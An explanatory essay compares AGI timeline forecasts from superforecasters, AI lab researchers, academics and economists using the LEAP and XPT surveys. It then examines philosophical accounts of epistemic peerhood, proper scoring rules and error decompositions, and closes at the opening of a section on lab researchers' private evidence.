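# Whether superforecasters, AI lab researchers, academics and economists are epistemic peers on AGI timelines

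## The four groups and what they now forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as people who are good at it. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and choosing one reasonable definition over another can move a forecast by decades.

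People tend to give their AGI timeline as a single year, normally the median, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. This leaves out most of the forecast, so two people who both name 2045 may disagree sharply about the chance of AGI by 2030. A full timeline assigns a probability to each year and leaves some for the possibility that AGI arrives after the last year considered or never.

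Four groups have some claim to expertise on when AGI will arrive: superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events; researchers at the companies that train the most advanced AI models; academic AI researchers; and economists. How much weight a member of one group should give the others' views depends partly on whether they are epistemic peers, the philosophers' term for people whose evidence and reasoning on a question are equally good. The four groups select their members for very different qualities, so this section begins with how people join them.

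### How people get into each group

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Most qualified through the tournament. The questions were mostly geopolitical and short-range. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Superforecasters were selected for general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI, though some have both.

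Lab researchers are the research and engineering staff of companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employers chose them for technical ability. Their views on timelines are worth hearing because they can see models and results before outsiders do. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says the leaders of these companies have the best view of the next generation of systems, but warns that the job attracts optimists and that optimism helps with fundraising. The researchers presumably have some of the same early access, and their jobs presumably attract optimists to some extent too. Executives give most of the interviews, so it is easy to mistake their forecasts for those of their staff.

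Academic AI researchers owe their positions to the judgement of other researchers. They know how the methods work and often where they fail. 80,000 Hours doubts that this makes them good forecasters, since a person can build a publication record on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

Economists study what happens to wages, prices and output once a technology works, including how long firms take to adopt it. Few of them can say whether a training method will keep working.

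In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that puts the same questions to all four groups. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, aiming for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Of the computer scientists, 41 are professors, including 30 at top-20 institutions, and 54 of the economists are professors. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public serve as a comparison group.

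These categories fit the four groups rather badly. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work at five leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), and Nvidia is mainly a chip designer. Those 20 people make up about 6% of the experts, while policy researchers, who belong to none of the four groups, make up 35%. Lab researchers therefore have hardly any influence on the "median expert" forecasts that FRI reports.

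The panelists put some work into their answers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Superforecasters wrote more than 200 words in 23% of their written rationales, compared with 8% for experts. Length is a crude measure of thought, but these figures don't suggest that the superforecasters were guessing.

### The forecast of spring 2026

LEAP's most recent AGI dates come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% probability that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, and their median year is 2047. Both dates are close to the 2047 that 80,000 Hours reports from a 2023 survey of published AI researchers,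 though that survey used a different definition.

FRI first asked how likely it is that, at some point before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel "will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists". It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must be able to "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors, measured against human performance in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

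LEAP's definition is strict in one respect, because a single profession that the system can't handle is enough to delay the date. It is more lenient in others, since the system needs no robot body and can cost several times as much as a person. The system must also be "commercially available", so a company's researchers could have one running internally for a year and AGI would not yet exist by this definition.

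A footnote to the same post defines the term differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter in requiring the system to beat the best person, rather than someone at the 90th percentile as in the main text. It is otherwise looser, with no cost limit, no requirement to cover every occupation and no panel vote. The main text's definition is fuller and probably closer to what panelists saw. FRI's post doesn't explain the discrepancy, so anyone who quotes "2050" should say which definition goes with it.

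The year is also conditional, and the condition is easy to drop. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives by year t, given that it arrives before 2100. The plain probability of arrival by year t is then

P(t) = 0.8 × F(t)

The unconditional median is the year when P(t) reaches 0.5, which requires F(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Experts put F at 0.5 in 2050 and 0.75 in 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date near 2057. Multiplying F by 0.8 also shows that the experts' forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and about 40% by 2050.

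This way of combining medians is approximate. Different panelists may have given the median answers to the two questions, so the product of the medians may not be the median of the products. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance before 2100 has no unconditional median this century, whatever year they gave for the second question. The straight line is also a simplification. Still, the correction of about seven years is more than twice the gap between experts and superforecasters.

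That gap is small. Superforecasters give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (0.8 × 0.5). Interpolating between the experts' 2039 and 2050 figures gives about 35% for the same year. The three-year difference in medians is also small compared with the 26 years covered by the middle half of the experts' conditional forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two later waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9, which covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, which covers benefits and closed on 7 July 2026. Many of the questions in both waves are about what would follow from an assumed pace of AI progress, and neither wave's published highlights include a new AGI date.

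### How the order changed after 2022

Superforecasters are now the group with the earlier date, which would have been surprising four years ago. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks spent four months making and debating forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the answers on AI. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would by 2030, and the AI specialists gave 9%. Another question asked for the date of "advanced AI", a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

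| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 (XPT, 2022) | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 (XPT, 2022) | 20.5% | 46% |
| Median year for "advanced AI" (XPT, 2022) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Median year for AGI, if before 2100 (LEAP, 2026) | 2047 | 2050 |
| Median year for eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (LEAP, 2026) | 2028 | 2030 |

The expert column for 2022 covers only the five AI specialists who answered the Bostrom question, so the 9% is simply the middle answer. The wider group of 12 to 15 experts gave 3% for 2030, much nearer to the superforecasters, but their 45.5% for 2050 was in line with the specialists. Over the tournament's four months of discussion, the standard deviation of the specialists' Bostrom forecasts roughly tripled, while that of the superforecasters fell by 42%.

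On the Bostrom question, the experts seem not to have moved since the tournament, with about 46% by 2050 then and about 40% now, while the superforecasters went from 20.5% by 2050 to about 40% by 2047. But that question depends on Bostrom's judgment, which is a poor match for LEAP's definition. An FRI survey taken just after the tournament is a closer match, because it defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. On that wording, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave 13% by 2070 and the experts as a whole 25%. The experts of 2026 give about 60% by 2065, which would be a large move for them too. The superforecasters started lower and finished with an earlier median, so they probably moved further on either comparison, but the exact size of the change can't be separated from the effect of the wording. For example, the same superforecasters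 who gave 13% by 2070 had just put "advanced AI" at 2060.

Timing explains much of this. XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters also kept revising faster than experts after LEAP began. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's measure of how much a technology changes society, on which electricity is a level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, superforecasters raised their mean rating by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, but superforecasters still ended lower, at 7.89 against 8.06.

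That last detail is a reason not to overstate the reversal. Superforecasters now have the earlier median forecast for AGI and for AI completing eight-hour software tasks, a milestone on the benchmark that the organisation METR uses to measure how long a task AI models can complete. But they remain a little more cautious about AI's overall impact, and they forecast slightly slower progress than experts across the first three LEAP waves. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that they also leaned towards slower progress than AI experts in a survey on economic effects by Karger and Kuusela (2026). The two groups' forecasts are now close, and which group expects faster progress depends on the question.

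Superforecasters do not all agree about AGI timelines. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using a Turing test as the criterion. Three months earlier, the XPT superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and the criteria differ. Samotsvety's members had also spent much longer thinking about AI, and 80,000 Hours points out that they had, in effect, been selected for believing it to be important.

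### Small differences between professions, large ones between people

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely significant. This gives little support to the common view that economists are sceptics and AI company staff are enthusiasts. On questions with a clear faster or slower direction, FRI made 408 comparisons between pairs of these categories, and 32 (7.8%) passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess of 12 is hard to interpret because the tests reuse the same respondents, but it is not a sign of a deep professional divide.

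Individual forecasts vary widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to uncertainty within each person's forecast. Knowing that someone is an economist is therefore little help in predicting what they expect.

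This evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to lab researchers' views. First, most people in the industry category work outside the five leading companies. Only 20 of the 76 work there, so the group's median might barely change even if those 20 held much shorter timelines than everyone else. Second, the comparisons come from Waves 1 to 3, which had no question about the year AGI arrives. Wave 8 had one, but FRI's published highlights pool all the experts into a single median. LEAP has therefore not yet shown whether lab researchers as a group expect AGI sooner than economists do. Even matching forecasts would not show that the groups are epistemic peers, since two people can reach the same number from very unequal evidence.

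The heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. The median expert of 2026 puts only about 20% on AGI by 2039. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the same month that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps all humans by 2027 or 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a more cautious forecast in August 2025 of five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' range as 2026 to 2029, which is a little early for Hassabis.

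Some of this contrast comes from definitions. None of the four leaders was talking about a system that beats the 90th percentile professional in every desk job at a capped price, and a remark in an interview is not a probability distribution. The leaders' disagreement with the other forecasts also doesn't make them wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and judged that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise reports that benchmark performance had outpaced the near-term expectations of most forecasters on its panel by late 2025. Both findings concern short-range progress, however, and the Institute's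 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found overall parity between superforecasters and domain experts on the XPT's short-range questions.

### The trouble with the scenario question

When FRI first compared its panel with the company leaders, it used a question that turned out to be flawed. Panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The original version of the paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

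FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal separates three questions that the paper had treated as one: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid", and what share of the panel will pick it.

The answers come apart even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it is not. Her answer to the second question should be

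0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

which is well above her actual belief about AI. The third question is stranger still. If she reads the 90% and the 20% as shares of panelists, her best answer depends on how FRI scores her. Squared error rewards the average of the possible vote shares, again about 36%. Absolute error rewards the median, which is 20%. FRI used squared error, but few people will have worked this out halfway through a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question. titotal concludes that nobody can now be sure which question the respondents were answering.

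FRI chose this design because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives researchers something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that having a stubborn expert predict what his colleagues will say, separately from what he thinks himself, is useful. titotal accepts the case for scoring but would have asked the direct question as well. FRI corrected the paper, which now says that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. Karger maintained that each of the paper's five main findings has other support, and titotal agrees that one bad question out of 18 does not invalidate them.

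A second complaint is harder to fix with an edit. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, since it includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. There was no slower option, so panelists who expected AI to stall had to pick "slow" along with those who expected such robots. Labelling that much progress "slow" may also have shifted panelists' sense of what is normal.

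The AGI question in Wave 8 shares part of the first problem, because it also depends on what a future panel will say. It asks for a probability, so it avoids the confusion over vote shares. But a majority of panelists could still be wrong about whether AGI exists, and when a panelist thinks AGI is likely, allowing for that error lowers their answer. A panelist who answers 80% and thinks the majority would be wrong one time in ten, in either direction, must put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 87.5%.

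## What makes two forecasters epistemic peers

When a superforecaster and a lab researcher disagree about when AGI will arrive, how far each should move towards the other depends on how good each is at answering the question. Philosophers usually start with easier cases. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split restaurant bills in their heads. They usually agree, and when they don't, each is right as often as the other. One evening, one gets $43 a head and the other $45. Neither is more tired or more confident than usual, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

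On a conciliatory view, people who find that they disagree with an epistemic peer should move substantially towards each other. On a steadfast view, someone who has assessed the evidence well can reasonably keep their original belief. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly 2006) defends a steadfast view, but *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Simpson 2013) reports that Kelly had softened by 2010 and thought that even someone who had judged the evidence correctly should give a peer's opinion some weight. Both camps accept that people should give considerable weight to someone clearly better placed than they are, so both need a way to tell peers from superiors.

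### Definitions that pick out different people

The term "epistemic peer" is usually traced to the philosopher Gary Gutting's *Religious Belief and Religious Skepticism* (1982). As Kelly quotes him, peers are alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". This definition doesn't require peers to have the same evidence, so a superforecaster and a lab researcher could be peers in Gutting's sense even if only the researcher had seen the results of the latest training run.

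Kelly adds a condition about evidence. On his definition, two people are epistemic peers on a question if and only if they are equals in their "familiarity with the evidence and arguments which bear on that question" and in "general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness, and freedom from bias". Familiarity requires more than access, so two people with the same file aren't peers if one has studied it closely and the other has skimmed it. Kelly also points out that the virtues vary with the subject, since a person can be objective about other people's work but hopeless at judging their own.

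Christensen keeps Kelly's two parts but requires only approximate equality. In a 2009 paper, he describes a peer as someone we have good reason to believe is our "(at least approximate) equal" in exposure to the evidence, intelligence, freedom from bias and so on. This may differ less from Kelly's view than it seems, because Kelly compares equality between peers to equality of height, where two people can count as the same height or not depending on how precisely we measure.

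Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines peers by how likely they are to be mistaken rather than by a list of qualities. A person counts a friend as a peer about a claim if and only if they think that, given that the two of them disagree about it, they are equally likely to be mistaken. Elga admits that this use of the term is nonstandard. He argues that it would be odd to call a friend a peer on a claim, however clever, honest and well informed the friend is, while thinking the friend more likely to be wrong if the two disagree.

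Elga's definition concerns whom a person *counts* as a peer, which can be a mistake. Misleading evidence may give someone good reason to think a wise adviser foolish, for example. Kelly's and Elga's definitions can also give different results for the same two people. An economist might grant that a colleague is equally able and has read all the same papers, yet still expect him to be wrong about AGI because of his views on related questions. They are peers by Kelly's definition, but the economist doesn't count the colleague as a peer in Elga's sense.

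### Equal on each count or equal overall

"Equal evidence" can mean the same evidence or evidence that is equally good. Christensen calls the first Evidential Equality and the second Evidential Parity. His example of parity is two people who poll separate but comparable samples and get conflicting results. He argues that they should move their estimates towards each other even though they share no data.

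The disagreements probably have different causes, though. Christensen is inclined to believe that a given body of evidence supports only one best answer. If so, when two people with the same evidence disagree, at least one of them has reasoned badly. Two pollsters with different samples can both reason perfectly and still disagree because one sample happened to be unrepresentative.

The four groups could realistically meet the standard only if it requires equally good evidence rather than the same evidence. A lab researcher's evidence is bound to differ from an economist's, so the question is whether one is a better guide to when AGI will arrive. That is harder to judge than whether their evidence is the same, because comparing what they have read won't settle it. A rough answer may be enough, since Christensen says that if one pollster's sample were slightly smaller than another's, her result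 should still substantially change the other's estimate.

"Equal" can also mean either equal in each quality or equal overall. Kelly's wording suggests equal in each quality, so someone with better evidence and worse judgement is not the peer of someone with worse evidence and better judgement. But he also says that a person with inferior evidence need not defer if they can claim "some compensating advantage". King (2012), in *Disagreement*, allows strengths to offset each other within reasoning ability: if Scott is better at logic than Tim, and Tim is better at reading instruments, they may be equally reliable overall. Under Elga's definition, any strength can offset any weakness, including weaker evidence, because only the chance of being mistaken matters.

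King adds that only relevant abilities count. A golf caddy who reads short putts better than the player is the player's epistemic superior on which way this putt will break, even if the caddy's IQ is ten points lower. By the same reasoning, a brilliant mathematician is not necessarily as good at forecasting technology as a less brilliant person with a better feel for trends.

### King's argument that peers are rare

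Much of the philosophical debate takes for granted that people often disagree with known peers. King doubts it. He sets out four conditions for what he calls acknowledged peer disagreement:

1. **Disagreement:** one person believes a claim and the other believes it is false.
2. **Same evidence:** both have the same evidence relevant to the claim.
3. **Disposition:** both are equally disposed to respond to that evidence appropriately.
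4. **Acknowledgement:** both have good reason to think that the other three conditions hold.

King accepts that people often meet the disagreement condition, but warns that even trained philosophers sometimes talk past one another without noticing. AGI forecasters are prone to this because they define AGI so differently. King also treats belief as all or nothing, whereas forecasters disagree when they give different probabilities to the same event.

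The evidence condition is much harder to meet. King starts with the narrowest account of evidence, where only arguments count, because people can at least share arguments by stating them. He imagines two philosophers who specialise in the same field, had similar training and have discussed at conferences why they disagree. Even so, each knows some arguments that the other doesn't.

To describe two people whose evidence matches, King imagines Peter and David, who read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences, and log their hours of reading and thinking so that the totals agree. Hardly anyone does this. If evidence also includes intuitions, experiences and background beliefs, matching it is even harder, because describing an experience to someone doesn't give them the experience. For example, a researcher who has spent months working with an unreleased model can't pass on that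 experience in a briefing.

For King, equal disposition is mostly a matter of equal reliability, meaning that two people with the same evidence are equally likely to reach the truth. Reliability depends on carefulness, honesty and freedom from bias, and also on which sources a person trusts. Suppose Smith trusts the *National Enquirer*, Jones trusts *The New York Times*, and the *Times* is more reliable. Jones will then be right more often, even if both read both papers. Similarly, one forecaster could trust a company's announcement about a model while another trusts an outsider's evaluation of it.

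Even people who are peers may lack good reason to think so. The simplest way to check someone's reasoning is to look at their track record, but King notes that track records are often hard to find. He makes an exception for simple questions and for beginners. For example, two students on their first day of organic chemistry may well have the same evidence because they have so little of it.

King considers the objection that his standard for peerhood is too strict, since peers needn't be mental duplicates. Kelly thinks everyday standards for intelligence and thoughtfulness are often loose enough for two people to count as equals. King replies that he requires only equally reliable dispositions, not identical ones, and that he chose the account of evidence on which two people can most easily share it. Even so, he thinks the people in many ordinary disputes are far from equal.

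He also thinks a looser standard has a drawback. Suppose two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one piece that only Holmes has, which proves the defendant guilty. The looser standard would count them as peers, but Holmes clearly shouldn't give up his belief because Mason disagrees.

King gives much stronger reasons to doubt that people have the same evidence than to doubt that their evidence is equally good. Christensen's pollsters can be peers without having read the same material. King also doesn't show how often one person's better evidence makes up for another's better judgement. But his acknowledgement condition is a serious obstacle on any definition of peerhood. Superforecasters at least have track records, though mostly on short-range questions, and nobody has a long record of forecasting anything much like AGI.

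### When nobody knows who is better placed

King thinks that even if peers are rare, it would be a mistake for a forecaster to ignore disagreement on the grounds that the people on the other side probably aren't peers. In many disputes it is unclear who has the better evidence or who is more likely to handle it well, and he argues that this uncertainty can itself unsettle a belief.

Under the principle he suggests, someone who knows that another person denies a claim is not rational in believing it unless they have reason to think that their own "total epistemic position" makes them more likely to be right. This position covers a person's evidence, their dispositions and how well they assessed the evidence on this occasion.

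The principle applies even if the other person is in fact worse placed, as long as one has no reason to think so. King gives a similar case, in which someone believes a claim only because another person told them, and then learns that this person is right half the time. The claim may still be true, but they no longer have a reason to believe it. King offers his principle as plausible and doesn't claim to have proved it. He also leaves open how strong a reason has to be, and whether it must be independent of the disputed question.

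A lab researcher who wants to set aside a superforecaster's later date for AGI needs some reason to think that the researcher is the better judge of timelines. Showing that the two aren't peers isn't enough, because the superforecaster could be the better judge.

People can also confuse not knowing of any difference between two forecasters with knowing that there is none. Frances, in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, introduces a peer both as someone over whom one can think of no relevant advantage and as someone who is just as likely to be right. A person can often think of no relevant advantage over a complete stranger, so their best guess may be that the stranger is equally reliable. That guess is enough to count the stranger as a peer on Elga's definition, but a single new fact could overturn it.

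People may also be biased when they judge who their peers are. King's paper is subtitled "A Good Peer is Hard to Find", and *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* (Betts 2023) adds that a good judge of peerhood is hard to find too.

### Peers who forecast in probabilities

Elga's definition has to be adapted for AGI timelines. Suppose one person gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and another gives 60%. Whether or not AGI arrives by then, neither person will have been exactly mistaken, since events with a 30% chance sometimes happen and events with a 60% chance sometimes don't. Elga has a version of his view for probabilities, but it is a rule for revising one's own forecast, not a test of whether the other forecaster is a peer.

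Probability forecasts can be compared with a scoring rule instead of being classed as mistaken or not. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI arrives by 2035, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.09 and 0.36. Christensen suggests this score as one way to compare two meteorologists who disagree about the chance of rain. Two forecasters can then count as peers on a question if their expected scores on it are equal.

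The scoring rule has to be proper, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they really think. The Brier score passes this test. Someone who thinks an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q = p. Absolute error fails the test. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an error of 0.42 if they say so, but only 0.30 if they claim to be certain. Under that rule an exaggerator could tie with a more knowledgeable forecaster who reports honestly, and the two would look like peers.

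Calibration alone is too weak a standard for epistemic peerhood. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says either 0% or 100% each day and is always right. The two are not peers, because the second is much more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0 compared with 0.21 for the first (lower is better).

Two forecasters who tie under one proper scoring rule may not tie under another. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, but the Brier score can't exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic score has no upper limit on the penalty for being nearly certain and wrong. An overconfident forecaster and an underconfident one could therefore have equal Brier scores and very different logarithmic scores. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right rule for a person depends on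 the decisions they expect to face. If so, whether two forecasters are peers depends partly on what the forecasts are for.

Elga's definition compares people only when they disagree, but two forecasters with equal expected scores overall also have equal expected scores across their disagreements. They get the same score whenever they give the same probability, so any difference in their expected scores must come from cases where their forecasts differ.

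That is only true on average, and the details of a particular disagreement can favour one side. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. In another of his examples, one person calculates the bill for a modest dinner as $28 and their friend says $280. If the first person finds $280 absurd, they can reasonably favour their own answer, unless the friend finds $28 equally absurd and each of them has been wrong about half the time in such cases. Similarly, if a forecaster tends to notice new technologies late, a late AGI date from them deserves more suspicion than an early one.

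The expectation must also belong to a particular person. That person should base it on what they know about the two forecasters and set aside their own reasoning about when AGI will arrive, a requirement philosophers call Independence.

### An insider and a superforecaster

Two forecasters can have equal expected scores and very different weaknesses. Consider an invented question: in what year will an AI system first complete a certain month-long software project on its own? Each forecaster names a single year, and the score is the squared error. Some of that error comes from events that no available evidence could have predicted, and it is the same for everyone. The rest divides into three parts:

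Expected squared error = missing evidence + faulty processing + bias²

Missing evidence is the extra error that would remain even if the forecaster reasoned perfectly from the evidence they have. Faulty processing is random error in turning that evidence into a forecast, so the same person might name a different year on another day. Bias is how much too early or too late the forecasts are on average. The parts add up this way if the processing errors average zero and are unrelated to the evidence and the outcome.

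| Forecaster | Missing evidence | Faulty processing | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider at an AI company | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Superforecaster | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The figures are in squared years, so a squared bias of 4 means a bias of two years. The insider's forecasts might be two years too early on average, and the superforecaster's two years too late. Both have a total of 10, so they are peers on Elga's definition as adapted to scores. But they fail both of Kelly's conditions for being peers, because the insider has better evidence and the superforecaster uses evidence better.

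The tie can also break easily. If the company published everything the insider knows, the superforecaster's error from missing evidence would fall from 5 to 1 and her total from 10 to 6, while the insider's total stayed at 10. They would no longer be peers, although neither had become better at reasoning. Correcting for bias could also break the tie. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts who estimate company earnings, argues that systematic bias is easier to observe and correct than other sources of error. If someone corrected the insider's two-year lean but not the superforecaster's lean, the insider's total would fall to 6, making the insider the better forecaster.

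*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to split gains in forecasting performance into those from reducing bias, reducing noise and extracting more valid information. The data come from four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same split to language models that learned to forecast under different scoring rules. The version rewarded with the Brier score gained more from information than any other version and little from reducing noise. Reducing noise made a comparatively large contribution for the version rewarded with the logarithmic score. Forecasters can therefore improve on the same measure for different reasons.

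However, "information" in such models does not correspond exactly to Kelly's evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains that two forecasters with access to the same information may choose to use different parts of it. Whether this counts as unequal evidence or unequal skill depends partly on definitions. A superforecaster who could have read a technical paper but didn't is less familiar with the evidence, in Kelly's terms, and may also have judged badly what was worth reading. A real comparison between an insider and a superforecaster would be much less clear-cut than the one in the table.

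### Peers on one part of a forecast

Elga notes that a person might count someone as a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Similarly, two forecasters can be peers on one part of a forecast but not on another. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that can do the work and is on sale at a capped price. To forecast when AGI will arrive under this definition, a person has to estimate when a company will first build such a system and how long it will take to reach the market at that price.

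Suppose a lab researcher has an expected squared error of 4 on the building date and 16 on the delay, and an economist has the reverse. If errors on the two parts are unrelated, each has a total of 20. They are peers on when AGI will arrive by LEAP's definition, but not on either part.

Two forecasters can be equally accurate overall without being peers on a particular disagreement. An AI researcher might be better at predicting when a company will build the system, and an economist better at predicting the delay that follows. If they agree on the building date but differ by five years on the delay, the researcher should give the economist's estimate more weight than their own. The reverse holds if they differ only on the building date.

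Two forecasters can also be peers on some years of a timeline and not on others. One way to score a full timeline is to add up the Brier scores for the probability of AGI by each year. Someone who follows the AI companies closely might do better on the next three years, while someone who studies the history of technology does better on the 2040s, and their totals might match. Those totals would be of little use to a government deciding on a policy that expires in 2029.

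Splitting a forecast into more parts makes it clearer where forecasters disagree, but leaves less evidence of how good anyone is at each part. For example, a forecaster may have hundreds of scored predictions about world events but none about how long a new AI system takes to reach the market.

### From groups to individuals

All these definitions compare two people, whereas much of the published evidence on AGI timelines compares groups. If people within each group vary a lot, a difference between group averages is weak evidence of how any two members compare. Suppose that superforecasters have an average expected error of 20 and lab researchers an average of 22, and that individuals' expected errors in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A randomly chosen lab researcher would then be more accurate than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 39% of the time.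 With a standard deviation of 1, the figure falls to about 8%.

Members of a single profession can differ a lot in accuracy. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* reports significant differences between earnings analysts, and individual bias accounts for a substantial part of them. Without that bias, decades of research on analysts' performance would have improved accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. So much bias is surprising, because analysts regularly find out whether they were right and could correct for it. People who forecast AGI get far less feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to be more alike in accuracy.

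Forecasts by LEAP's panelists also vary much more between individuals than between professions, but this doesn't imply that the panelists' reliability varies as much. One person can forecast 30% and another 80% and have equal expected scores, if their evidence is different but equally good and they reason from it equally well.

Group membership is still useful when nothing else is known about a forecaster. Someone who knows only that a stranger is an economist can reasonably start from how well economists forecast on average. If the economist has hundreds of scored forecasts on similar questions, that record should count for much more than the average.

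A group's median forecast can also be much more accurate than its typical member's forecast. Averaging many people's forecasts largely cancels their random errors, but not the gaps in evidence and biases they all share. For 100 insiders like the one in the table, with the same missing evidence and the same bias but independent processing errors, the expected squared error of the average forecast is about 5 (1 + 0.05 + 4). For 100 superforecasters like the one in the table, on the same assumptions, it is about 9 (5 + 0.01 + 4). Each insider is a peer of each superforecaster on Elga's definition, but the insiders' average is much more accurate. Much the same would be true of medians, so a group whose median proves more accurate may not have more accurate members.

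## What lab researchers know that outsiders do not

Lab researchers use models that aren't available to the public and see results that their employers may never publish. If this private evidence is a good guide to when AGI will arrive, outsiders don't have evidential parity with lab researchers, and they need much better judgement to forecast as accurately.

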